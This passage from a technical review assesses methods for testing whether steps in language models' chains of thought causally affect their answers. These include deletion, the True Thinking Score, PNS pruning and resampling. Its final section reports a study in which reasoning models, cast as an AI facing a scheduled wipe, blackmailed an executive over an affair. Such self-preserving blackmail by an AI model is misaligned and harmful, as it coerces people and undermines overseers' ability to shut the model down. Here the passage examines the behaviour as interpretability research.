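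The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, have the same problem. Given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, and shuffling the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 50% for both. Unless something made o4-mini reverse its answers, most of its replies probably contained no readable answer. One possible cause is the provider's content filter, which led the experimenters to use GSM8K instead of SST-2 for another test of o4-mini. Another is a length limit that the model reached while reasoning, before it could reply.

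This matters because a missing answer counts as a changed answer. A model that gave no readable reply to any of the new prompts would have 100% necessity and 0% sufficiency, and so would get a perfect score of 1. The experimenters could have detected this by sending the full chain back unaltered and checking whether the answer stayed the same. None of their prompts contained the unaltered chain, so $v(\text{all})$ is missing.

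They did catch one such error. Their program for AG News looked for the topic "World" first, and found the word in 475 of Claude Opus's 497 responses, often in phrases like "real-world implications". This error made Claude's necessity appear to be 73%, but it was 3.5% after they corrected the program.

### Private reasoning and fresh reasoning

The experimenters deleted sentences from the visible response. Models such as o4-mini reason privately before they write a response, and OpenAI does not show users that reasoning in full. Such a model may have written the deleted sentences as part of an explanation after it had settled on the answer. If a deletion changes the answer, this shows that a new run of the model relies on the explanation it receives, but not that the original answer depended on those sentences.

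The new prompts used the same settings as the original ones, and their wording did not stop a model from reasoning privately again. A model that did so could have worked out the answer again from the question. Low necessity would then show that the model can do without the deleted sentence, but not that the sentence was decorative the first time. Solving the problem again could also explain how Kimi reached 90.9% sufficiency on GSM8K from a single sentence. High necessity would be more impressive if the replies were readable, because the model would have followed the altered text even though it could have solved the problem again.

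The measure $v(S)$ avoids both problems, since it tests the chain of thought itself and leaves no room for fresh reasoning.

### When the evidence conflicts

Basu and Chakraborty also varied the evidence itself. They wrote four artificial tasks of 100 examples each and measured necessity for four models:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
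| Conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Several features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Sequential arithmetic | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

A review with conflicting cues might praise the story and criticise the acting. The paper reports that such reviews consistently produced the highest necessity in the three models other than MiniMax, and concludes that conflicting cues elicit genuine reasoning. These reviews did produce the highest necessity in DeepSeek and Claude, but GPT-OSS had higher necessity on two of the other tasks.

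Removing one reason is likely to change the verdict when the reasons on each side are nearly balanced, but not when they all point the same way, because the others are enough to support it. Claude's necessity rose from 3% to 35% with no change in its training, which fits the more modest explanation that low necessity often reflects redundant evidence. The paper argues against this explanation.

On reviews with one cue, 100% of deletions changed MiniMax's answer. This result is hard to trust because the review was still in the prompt, and random guessing between the two possible answers would have preserved about half of them.

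### Long solutions to competition problems

Deleting one step has even less effect on the long chains of reasoning models. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested four reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They used only chains that led to correct answers, and called a step critical if deleting it changed the answer.

| Model | Steps deleted | Critical steps | Share | Average steps per chain |
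|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 743 | 62 | 8.3% | 21 |
| QwQ-32B | 2,604 | 3 | 0.1% | 46 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 1,416 | 7 | 0.5% | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 3,744 | 8 | 0.2% | 62 |

Only 80 of the 8,507 steps were critical. The paper reports that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable, which is true for every model, but the models differ widely. If the tested chains were of average length, R1's rate of 8.3% is nearly two critical steps per chain, while the other three models had about one critical step in every six to twenty chains.

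It is not entirely clear which model gave the answer after a deletion. According to the paper's methods appendix, it was the model that had written the chain. The experimenters ended its thinking, told it that one step was missing and had it complete the words "The final answer is". But the discussion of these results refers to the answer "the judge" produces, and the outside judge elsewhere in the paper is GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini gave the answers, the results would show how well another model can reconstruct a solution with a gap in it, not what the original model depends on. The choice of model made a large difference when Zhai and colleagues cut the same chains short. Qwen3 could do without the last 91% of its steps on average, whereas GPT-4o-mini could do without only the last 31%.

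Either way, the answer was still easy to recover after most deletions. When they kept only the end of a chain, QwQ's answers could be recovered every time, even from the last 5% of the text. Deleting an earlier step leaves this ending in place, so the result can be copied from it. Basu and Chakraborty's opening example has the same feature. They ask whether Claude would still choose B without its observation about a patient's blood cells, but the last of its 11 steps reads "Answer: B". *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* guards against such shortcuts by first testing whether any step yields the answer on its own.

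The two sets of experiments gave very different results on GSM8K. Zhai and colleagues found that none of 698 steps were critical for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model, and 4.4% were critical for the 7-billion-parameter version. Basu and Chakraborty report 91% and 93% for the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, because the smallest and largest models both have low figures. The way the experimenters collected answers is a more plausible explanation. Zhai and colleagues' prompt left the model little to do except fill in a number, while a free reply could lack a readable answer and be counted as a change.

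### Sentences, tokens and what replaces them

Results also depend on the size of the piece that the experimenter removes. *ICE*, by the same two researchers as *The illusion of reasoning*, compares interventions on tokens with interventions on whole steps. On 50 GSM8K problems, the necessity scores were:

| Model | By tokens | By steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.85 |
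| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.48 | 0.08 |

R1-7B seems to make little use of its reasoning by one measure and heavy use of it by the other. Qwen3-0.6B shows the opposite pattern, so there is no simple way to convert one score into the other. With 50 problems, the standard error is at most about 0.07, much too small to explain these differences.

Even two step-level tests can disagree. *ICE* bases its step-level scores on random subsets containing a fifth of the steps. Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence at a time and found a necessity of 55% for Qwen3-0.6B and 5% for Qwen3-8B, the reverse of the order in *ICE*. Redundancy could explain why the larger model coped with losing one sentence but not several. It can't explain why the smaller model was affected less by the test that removed more, so some other difference between the procedures must also affect the results.

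What an experimenter puts in place of the missing text can change the result too. In its main experiments, *ICE* tests words in the input. It keeps the fifth of the words that an explanation method marks as most important, and measures how often these preserve the model's prediction better than random selections of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the marked words did better than random selections 86.4% of the time when the experimenters deleted the rest. When they filled the gaps with words from other examples, the rate fell to 42.6%, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, the same change raised Llama's rate from 71.3% to 91.8%, so an experimenter can't correct for the bias from deletion by subtracting a constant.

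For reasoning steps, the size of the deleted unit also determines which premises are removed together. In the theatre example with four facts, deleting any one fact has no effect. But suppose the model writes two of the facts in one sentence: "It has 18 rows, and the stalls hold 340 people." Deleting that sentence removes a fact that each route needs, and the probability of 540 falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The model has the same information and two routes as before, but deleting one sentence at a time now reveals a critical step.

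Zhai and colleagues checked whether their way of dividing the text mattered. They merged fragments shorter than a threshold into the preceding step, and varied the threshold from 6 to 24 words. The share of R1's steps that they could cut from the end stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. This suggests that the threshold matters little for truncation, where larger units only make the position of the cut less precise. It doesn't show the same for deletion, where merging two steps replaces two separate deletions with a joint one.

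## Combining necessity and sufficiency in one score

Deleting one step at a time misses redundant steps, because the remaining steps still yield the answer. Testing the same step again with the others damaged could reveal its effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) run the first test (necessity) and the second (sufficiency) on every step and average the results into a True Thinking Score. In a post about the method, Zhao and colleagues distinguish "and" steps (linked steps), which determine the answer jointly with earlier ones, from "or" steps (redundant steps), where either the step or the earlier ones would be enough. The necessity test is meant to detect "and" steps, and the sufficiency test is meant to detect "or" steps.

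### How the score works

To score a step, the experimenters cut the chain right after it, add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability that the model gives the answer it reached with its full chain. They do this under four conditions:

| | Step intact | Step altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | $p_{11}$ | $p_{10}$ |
| Earlier steps altered | $p_{01}$ | $p_{00}$ |

Each row gives a treatment effect, the difference that the step makes in that context. The score is the average size of the two effects:

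$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p_{11} - p_{10}| + |p_{01} - p_{00}|\big)$$

If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the effects are 0.3 and 0.1 and the score is 0.2. Because the formula ignores signs, a step that pushes the model away from its final answer also scores above zero.

The experimenters alter a step by adding a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to each number in it. If the step being scored contains no numbers, they drop it. In the earlier steps, they change only the numbers.

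The sufficiency half of the score is therefore close to a negation test, which keeps one premise and assumes the others are false. But the sufficiency half alters only the steps before the one being tested, and neither half includes anything the model wrote after that step.

### Many low scores and a few high ones

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores close to zero, and mostly use a cut-off of 0.005. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored at or below this cut-off. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the highest average score of the eight large models they compared. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations.

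High scores were rare. On AIME problems, steps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

A separate replication, Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, used 50 MATH problems per model:

| Model | Steps per problem | At or below 0.005 | Self-checks at or below 0.005 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.7 | 59.3% | 56.5% | 58% |
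| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.1 | 55.1% | 54.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.3 | 35.1% | 36.3% | 70% |

The shares resemble the original ones, but the replication measures the probability of the correct answer, not of the model's own answer. When a model is heading for a wrong answer, the probability of the correct one may stay near zero however a step is changed. The step will then score near zero even if the wrong answer depends on it. Thinking Machines reports near-zero scores throughout the chains that led to wrong answers, and infers that the model never found a viable path. The scores would also be near zero if the model had closely followed a wrong path. Since 30% to 42% of the problems ended in wrong answers, this probably inflates the shares, most of all for the weakest model.

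The title of the original paper refers to "aha moments", when a model writes something like "wait" and checks its work. Zhao and colleagues found that 12% of these steps by Qwen-7B scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those by a small Nemotron model. Thinking Machines found much higher shares and concluded that self-verification is often fake. But in its figures, self-checks are decorative about as often as other steps, so this doesn't seem specific to self-checking.

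Other evidence also suggests that checks achieve little. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at what models did after first stating an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. When the researchers cut off 62 failed attempts after the first wrong answer and asked for a fuller kind of reflection, with examples, 43 ended in the right answer. So these models could often benefit from a check, though the checks they wrote unprompted rarely helped.

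### The order effect

The theatre examples show how the score treats different structures. The calculations below are this report's own and, for simplicity, treat corruption as deletion. Step 1 has no earlier steps, so both halves of its score are $v(1) - v(\text{none})$. For step 2, the halves are $v(\text{both}) - v(1)$ and $v(2) - v(\text{none})$.

| Step | Necessity half | Sufficiency half | Score |
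|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, step 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Linked, step 2 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.425 |
| Redundant, step 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Redundant, step 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| Cumulative, step 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cumulative, step 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The score detects the second redundant step, which deletion alone almost misses. But like the truncation score, it depends on the order of the steps. The first linked step scores 0.02 and the second about 0.43, while the first redundant step scores 0.80 and the second about 0.43.

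For step 2, the score equals the Shapley value, because with only two steps that value is the average of the step's effects with and without the other step in place. When the experimenters test step 1, they ask for the answer before the model has written step 2. To calculate step 1's Shapley value, they would also have to test it with step 2 in place.

Averaging also hides whether a step's score comes from necessity or sufficiency. The second linked step and the second redundant step both score 0.425, but nearly all of the linked step's score comes from the necessity half, while nearly all of the redundant step's score comes from the sufficiency half. Zhao and colleagues found that the two halves often disagree for the same step, and used this to argue that both are needed. Reporting the halves separately would be more informative than reporting their average.

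In a longer linked argument, only the last step gets much credit. Suppose a problem needs all 20 steps of a chain, and the model has almost no chance of guessing the answer until the end. The first 19 steps will then score close to zero, so 95% of the chain will count as decorative. The same chain would get full marks under the deletion-based score in *The illusion of reasoning*.

In the post, Zhao and colleagues argue that the many low scores on AIME challenge the idea that models reason more faithfully on harder problems. But harder problems usually take more steps, and a long argument in which every step is needed will have a low average score.

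### Three facts out of four score zero

The score works less well on the example with four facts. Rows and seats together give 540, and so do stalls and balcony, but no single fact does on its own.

| Fact | Necessity half | Sufficiency half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 rows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 seats per row | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 |
| 340 in the stalls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 in the balcony | 0 | 0 | 0 |

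The necessity half of the score gives the same result as truncation, which finds that the answer depends only on the seats-per-row step. The sufficiency half is meant to detect the second route by removing the earlier steps, but testing the balcony step this way also removes the stalls step, which the balcony step depends on.

All four facts can affect the answer, since each belongs to a minimal sufficient set. To find the balcony's contribution, an experimenter would have to remove the rows or the seats and leave the stalls in place. In general, the score tests a step only with all the earlier steps present or all of them removed, so it misses any step that matters only when some are present and others are removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy in nature" and may not capture every causal pathway.

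### Do later steps matter more?

Zhao and colleagues and Thinking Machines both found that later steps score higher on average. Thinking Machines concludes that models commit to an answer late and that early steps "explore without making progress". The order effect is another possible explanation, at least for chains of mostly linked steps, but it would work against the trend in chains of mostly redundant ones.

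A third possibility is that late sentences often state the answer. If a sentence reads "so the total is 540" and the experimenters change it to 542, the model may copy the new number. That sentence would score highly because it states the result, whether or not it helped produce it.

Other designs don't show the same trend. Jia and Mu inserted an error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a chain and let the model continue. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 33.5% of the early cases, 27.4% of the middle ones and 22.5% of the late ones. An early error can spread through the text that follows, whereas the True Thinking Score is computed by stopping the model before that happens. Jia and Mu warn that position is confounded with task difficulty and the number of steps left, so their figures don't prove that early steps matter more. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought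 Reasoning* (2026) estimated how the probability of each part of a chain depends on the parts before it, and found that both the first and the last steps had special influence.

The corruption test by Scalena and colleagues offers some evidence that early steps matter jointly. Altering numbers up to the commitment boundary often changed the answer, even though confidence typically rose sharply only at the boundary. But some of the altered numbers may have been in the boundary sentence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the steps before it.

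The most direct test would be to swap steps that do not build on each other, such as the number of rows and the number of seats per row, and score them again. If the scores depend on a step's position rather than its content, the order effect is responsible. The experimenters could also score each early step with the later steps it combines with included, and ask for the answer only at the end. They would have to remove later sentences that restate the result so that the model could not copy it. If the trend persisted after both changes, that would be good evidence that the models depend more on later steps.

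Shapley values would remove the order effect, but *SalaMAnder* (2025) notes that the number of evaluations needed to calculate them exactly grows exponentially with the number of components. It approximates the values for mathematical expressions by sampling small groups of other expressions.

### When altering the context doesn't remove the answer

The calculations above treat corruption as deletion, but changing a step's numbers may have a smaller or larger effect than deleting it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence in cot *x* by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not they had also altered the earlier steps. They present the check as decorative. However, the earlier steps end with "cot *x*", which contains no numbers to change,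 so the answer was still in the text when they tested whether the check could produce it alone.

In other cases the altered context misleads the model. Suppose the first guidebook now gives 538 seats and the second still gives 540. The second would be sufficient by itself, but if the model uses the first guidebook's total, the sufficiency test gives the second no credit. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their idea of a decorative check with a similar case, in which a model follows altered steps despite a correct check after them. This shows that the check failed to override an error, but not that it would have had no effect without a competing claim.

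If a model can answer directly from the question, every step will score low, as in the deletion tests. Scalena and colleagues excluded such questions, but Zhao and colleagues don't mention doing so. Excluding them would show how many of the low scores on MATH come from problems the models can solve without written reasoning.

### Do the scores predict anything?

To test whether the score was useful, Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps that Nemotron3-Super-120B had written for MATH problems, removed the lowest-scoring half and gave the model the rest. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

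This test deletes half the steps together, so it can show something that the scores of individual steps can't. The remaining half was usually sufficient, but the removed half wasn't necessarily irrelevant, because it may have contained a second way to reach the answer. The position of the steps may also have contributed to the result. If high-scoring steps tend to come late and state the answer, the model can simply copy it when those steps are kept. Pruning the same number of steps from the beginning would be a useful control.

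They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of the pruned chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third, which leaves about 67% of the original length. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with a fifth fewer tokens.

The other test was steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal values while it runs. To get the pattern, they averaged the internal values for steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. They expected adding the pattern to a step to make the model use that step, and subtracting the pattern to make the model ignore the step.

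They tried this on steps with altered numbers. In one test, the model had answered correctly despite the alteration, and they counted how often adding the pattern made it answer wrongly. In the other, the alteration had misled the model, and they counted how often subtracting the pattern restored the right answer. Some of the results, with a random pattern of the same size for comparison, were:

| Model and problems | Made to use the step | Random pattern | Made to ignore the step | Random pattern |
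|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AMC | 55.0% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 26.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME | 39.0% | 6.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

(AMC is an easier American competition than AIME. Each figure comes from whichever layer of the model gave the strongest effect.)

The paper's claim that making a model ignore a step worked far better than random steering holds for Qwen on AMC, but for Llama on MATH the difference is only six points. Making a model use a step gives the clearer result, but any wrong answer counted as a success in that test, so the model may not have followed the particular error in the step.

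On MATH, a pattern built from the necessity half alone had success rates of 10.0% and 41.6% in the two tests, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% for the pattern built from the full score. This supports including the sufficiency half. The full-score pattern might still partly represent position or the presence of the answer, since steps scoring above 0.9 probably differ from steps scoring zero in both respects. Comparing high- and low-scoring steps from the same part of the chain would help rule this out.

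Jia and Mu had less success with steering. They looked for patterns that distinguish following an error from ignoring or correcting it. Steering with single patterns did not reliably change Gemma-2-9B-IT's behaviour in 11,556 runs. Combining eight patterns changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed an error. Jia and Mu derived their patterns differently, so the two results may be compatible, but they make it harder to believe that one simple internal switch controls whether any model uses a step.

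### Letting the model continue after the change

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first posted in June 2025, combines the two ideas differently. It uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a measure that Judea Pearl developed for causes in general. For a reasoning step, this is the probability that the model is right with the original chain $S$ and wrong with a chain $S'$ in which someone has replaced the step and the model has written the rest again:

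$$\text{PNS} = P(\text{right with } S \text{ and wrong with } S')$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same run, so estimating this requires an assumption. The method first checks whether the original chain gives the correct answer. If it does, the method treats the chain as fully sufficient, and the formula becomes

$$\text{PNS} = 1 - P(\text{right with } S')$$

If the model still succeeds in 3 of 10 runs after the replacement, the step scores 0.7. The word "sufficiency" in the name is a little misleading, because the method checks sufficiency once, for the whole chain, and each step's score measures only necessity. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism.

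Letting the model continue largely removes the order effect for linked steps. If someone changes "18 rows" to "17 rows", the model can then write "30 seats per row" and answer 510, so the first linked step gets credit too. But redundant steps still get little credit. When one guidebook's total is wrong, the model may use the other's, and the same can happen with the two pairs in the four-step example. The method tries to stop the model from restating the replaced step, but the model can still reach the same answer another way.

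The method removes low-scoring steps one after another. For QwQ-32B-Preview on MATH-500, this cut the average chain from 50 steps to 11 while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the method removed redundant reasoning. But the published procedure prunes only chains that already reach the correct answer, so pruning can't have produced the additional correct answers.

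Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to ten questions. After pruning, the average score per step rose from 0.41 to 0.88, and the lowest from 0.21 to 0.67. They conclude that the original chains contained many unnecessary steps, but note that the sample is small. The rise alone is weak evidence for this, because removing the lowest scores from any list raises its average. Pruning can also make a previously unnecessary step necessary. With two guidebooks that each give the total, replacing one leaves a 90% chance of the right answer, so each scores 0.10. Removing the first guidebook raises the second's score to 0.90, even though its content hasn't changed, because the first no longer supplies the total.

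The measure also lacks a baseline for what the model would have written anyway. Suppose a model solves a problem on 25% of attempts, which was DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy on AIME before pruning, and one of its successful chains opens with a filler sentence. If someone replaces that sentence and the model rewrites the rest, it will succeed about 25% of the time. The filler sentence scores 0.75 because the measure counts the effect of losing all the later steps as the effect of that sentence. To isolate the sentence's effect, the experimenter has to let the model rewrite the rest of the chain with and without it.

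## Resampling the reasoning from a chosen sentence

Resampling experiments have a model rewrite the rest of its reasoning with and without a given sentence, and compare the resulting answers. A filler sentence such as "Okay, let's see" should barely change the answers, and so should score close to zero.

### How *Thought Anchors* scores a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues took two chains for each of their ten mathematics problems, one that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. R1-Distill Qwen-14B had written all twenty. They scored each sentence in four stages:

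1. They cut the chain just before the sentence and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a replacement sentence, which may or may not resemble the original.
2. They kept only the continuations whose replacement had a different meaning. A small language model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a replacement counted as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8, where 1 means identical.
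3. They cut the chain just after the original sentence and had the model continue 100 times from there.
4. They compared the two distributions of final answers.

With $S$ for the original sentence and $T$ for its replacement, the score is

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,P(a \mid T \text{ differs from } S)\;\|\;P(a \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$. Suppose the model answers 540 on 90% of runs and 480 on 10% when the sentence is in place, but 540 on 60% and 480 on 40% when a different sentence replaces it. The importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the two distributions were the same, it would be zero.

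*Legibility is Not Interpretability* argues that this score can't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. Shifts between two irrelevant answers also raise the score. The paper instead proposes measuring the sentence's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. This is the probability of the original answer with the sentence kept, minus the probability of that answer when the model continues from just before the sentence.

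The advantage includes every continuation, even those where the replacement means the same as the original. This makes a large difference when the model was going to write much the same sentence anyway. Suppose it states a certain fact in 90 of 100 continuations. It reaches its original answer 90% of the time when it states the fact and 30% of the time when it doesn't, which is 84% overall. The advantage is only 6 percentage points (90 minus 84), but the filtered comparison gives 60 (90 minus 30). The advantage measures how far the sentence moved the model from what it was already likely to do. The filtered comparison is closer to measuring how much the answer depends on what the sentence says, but its 30% here comes from ten continuations and has a standard error of about 14 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

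### Plans, calculations and the base-16 problem

One of the ten problems is to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplied five by four and got 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

When Bogdan and colleagues resampled this chain, the chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settled on 20 bits. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggested calculating the number in decimal and using that to work out the number of bits. The model then got 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and so needs 19 bits. Sentence 13 had the highest importance in the chain. They list five replacements for it, of which two led to the right answer and three, such as a proposal to start with the first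 digit as 0110, led to a wrong one.

A forced answer at sentence 13 misses its role, because the model has a plan at that point but hasn't calculated anything. Across the twenty chains, forced answers favoured sentences that calculate, whereas resampling favoured sentences that make plans or express uncertainty, including those where the model backtracks. Both results can be right, because the tests treat the later text differently:

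| Test of a sentence | Later text | What a change in the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Stays as it was | An effect that does not pass through later text |
| Forced answers before and after the sentence | Never written | An effect on an immediate answer |
| Resampling | The model writes it again | The total effect, including any that passes through later text |

A calculation puts a number into the text that the model can use at once, so it improves a forced answer. If the experimenter resamples the calculation, the model will usually repeat it and reach the same answer. A plan adds no number, but it can determine which calculations the model does. Deleting sentence 13 from the finished chain would leave the whole decimal calculation in place, so the answer would probably stay the same. Even deleting one of the products might not change the answer, because the model later reworked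 them all as a check.

So a low resampling score for a calculation doesn't mean the answer doesn't depend on it. The similarity filter may also lower these scores. An embedding would probably treat "6 × 256 = 1536" and "6 × 256 = 1636" as nearly identical, so the filter would discard the continuations that show what happens when the calculation is wrong. With plans, the filter can keep replacements that mean the same thing as the original. One replacement for sentence 13 was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", which proposes the same approach and led to the right answer. If its wording was different enough to pass the filter, it made sentence 13 look less important than it was. The threshold of 0.8 was also the median similarity between the originals and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction.

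Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with a Llama model on the same problems. Other work qualifies this pattern. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls a step consequential if it changes the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. In correct solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, the two types of step that were most often consequential were calculations and expressions of uncertainty. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports that in legal reasoning, the most important sentences mostly recalled facts.

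The type of a sentence is a weak guide to whether the answer depends on it. With thinking mode off, only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. After a later sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

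### Effects of one sentence on another

Resampling can also measure how much a sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often something like the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. One of the ten problems asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model calculated a difference of 89, remarked that this seemed quite large, and decided to go through each step again. Bogdan and colleagues found that the calculated difference raised the probability of the remark by 24 percentage points and the probability of the recheck by 17 points. The remark raised the probability of the recheck by 32 points. Some of the 17-point effect presumably occurred because the calculated difference made the remark more likely, but we can't tell how much from the total effect alone.

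To isolate the more direct effects, they used attention suppression. Attention lets a transformer use earlier positions when it computes the next token. They blocked all attention to one sentence, left the rest of the chain unchanged and measured how the model's probabilities for each later token changed. Because the wording is fixed, the result excludes any effect caused by a change in wording. It can still include indirect effects, because blocking the sentence can also change the model's internal values at the sentences in between.

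In the base-16 chain, suppression linked sentence 12 to the point where a discrepancy between 19 and 20 bits comes up, and to the later explanation about leading zeros. Bogdan and colleagues interpret this as two conflicting conclusions that together produce the discrepancy. If so, the two conclusions are linked steps, because neither reveals a discrepancy alone. But blocking one sentence at a time can't establish that. Sentence 12 also expresses doubt about the 20-bit answer in sentence 11, so that doubt could explain the link instead.

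Suppression and resampling results correlate only modestly. Some disagreement is expected, because suppression measures a direct effect and resampling a total one, but it makes validating one method against the other difficult. Bogdan and colleagues also looked at "receiver heads", parts of the attention mechanism that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling and at 0.19 with its effect under suppression. They acknowledge that suppression makes the model process information unlike anything it normally encounters. In the legal study, most dependencies found by masking were between neighbouring sentences, and many of the longer-range ones may have come from shared words.

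*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* offers another way to estimate effects within a fixed chain. The method deletes each part in turn and measures how probable the original wording of every later part remains. On GSM8K, its scores predicted the effects of further changes to the text up to 15% to 30% better than attention suppression did. It needs only about one pass through the model for each part of the chain, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the deleted part.

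### When a removed reason comes back

If an experimenter replaces a sentence and lets the model continue, the model may make the same point two sentences later. The answer will then stay the same even if it depends on that point. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, they search the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If it is similar enough, they resample again from there. They repeat this until the content stops reappearing or they reach a limit. The content's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

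They then calculate the importance of the sentence from the runs in which its content stayed absent, a measure they call counterfactual++ importance:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,P(a \mid \text{nothing from } S \text{ onwards resembles } S)\;\|\;P(a \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

If the model writes a deleted reason again, the deletion has little effect on the answer, but the answer may still depend on that reason, just as an argument can depend on an unstated premise that the reader supplies. An experimenter can detect the rewritten reason in the text and remove it again, but resampling can't remove a premise that the model supplies internally without writing it down.

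A reason that returns is also different from a second, independent reason. In the theatre example, a model that loses the sentence about 18 rows might recall the 18 rows again, or it might add up the stalls and the balcony instead. The answer is 540 in both cases. Suppose the model reaches 540 on 95% of runs when it has a reason for that answer and on 15% when it has none, and that it rewrites a lost reason 80% of the time. These invented figures give:

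| What the sentence is | 540 after replacing it once | 540 if its content stays absent | 540 if the other reason stays absent too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reason, which the model often rewrites | 79% | 15% | 15% |
| One of two independent reasons | 95% | 95% | 15% |
| Inert, because the answer rests on another reason | 95% | 95% | 15% |

Keeping the content absent shows the importance of a reason that the model would otherwise write again. It doesn't distinguish a redundant reason from an inert sentence, and in this table, neither does removing both the sentence and the other reason. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to remove the other reason while keeping the sentence. The answer then stays the same only if the sentence is a reason in its own right.

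*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that removing a single step had a small effect. Repeated resampling would be the wrong way to address this, because the other steps stayed in place and the model didn't need to write the missing reason again.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied their method to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment". The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a company's emails. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., in seven minutes, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose Kyle. Their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which seem to explain the threat.

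For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Macar and colleagues took 20 chains that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times at each sentence. When they replaced each sentence only once, all sentence types looked about equally important. When they kept the sentence's content from reappearing, sentences that formed a plan stood out. Self-preservation sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to eliminate in all four models, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that they are rationalisations of the decision to blackmail and do not drive it.

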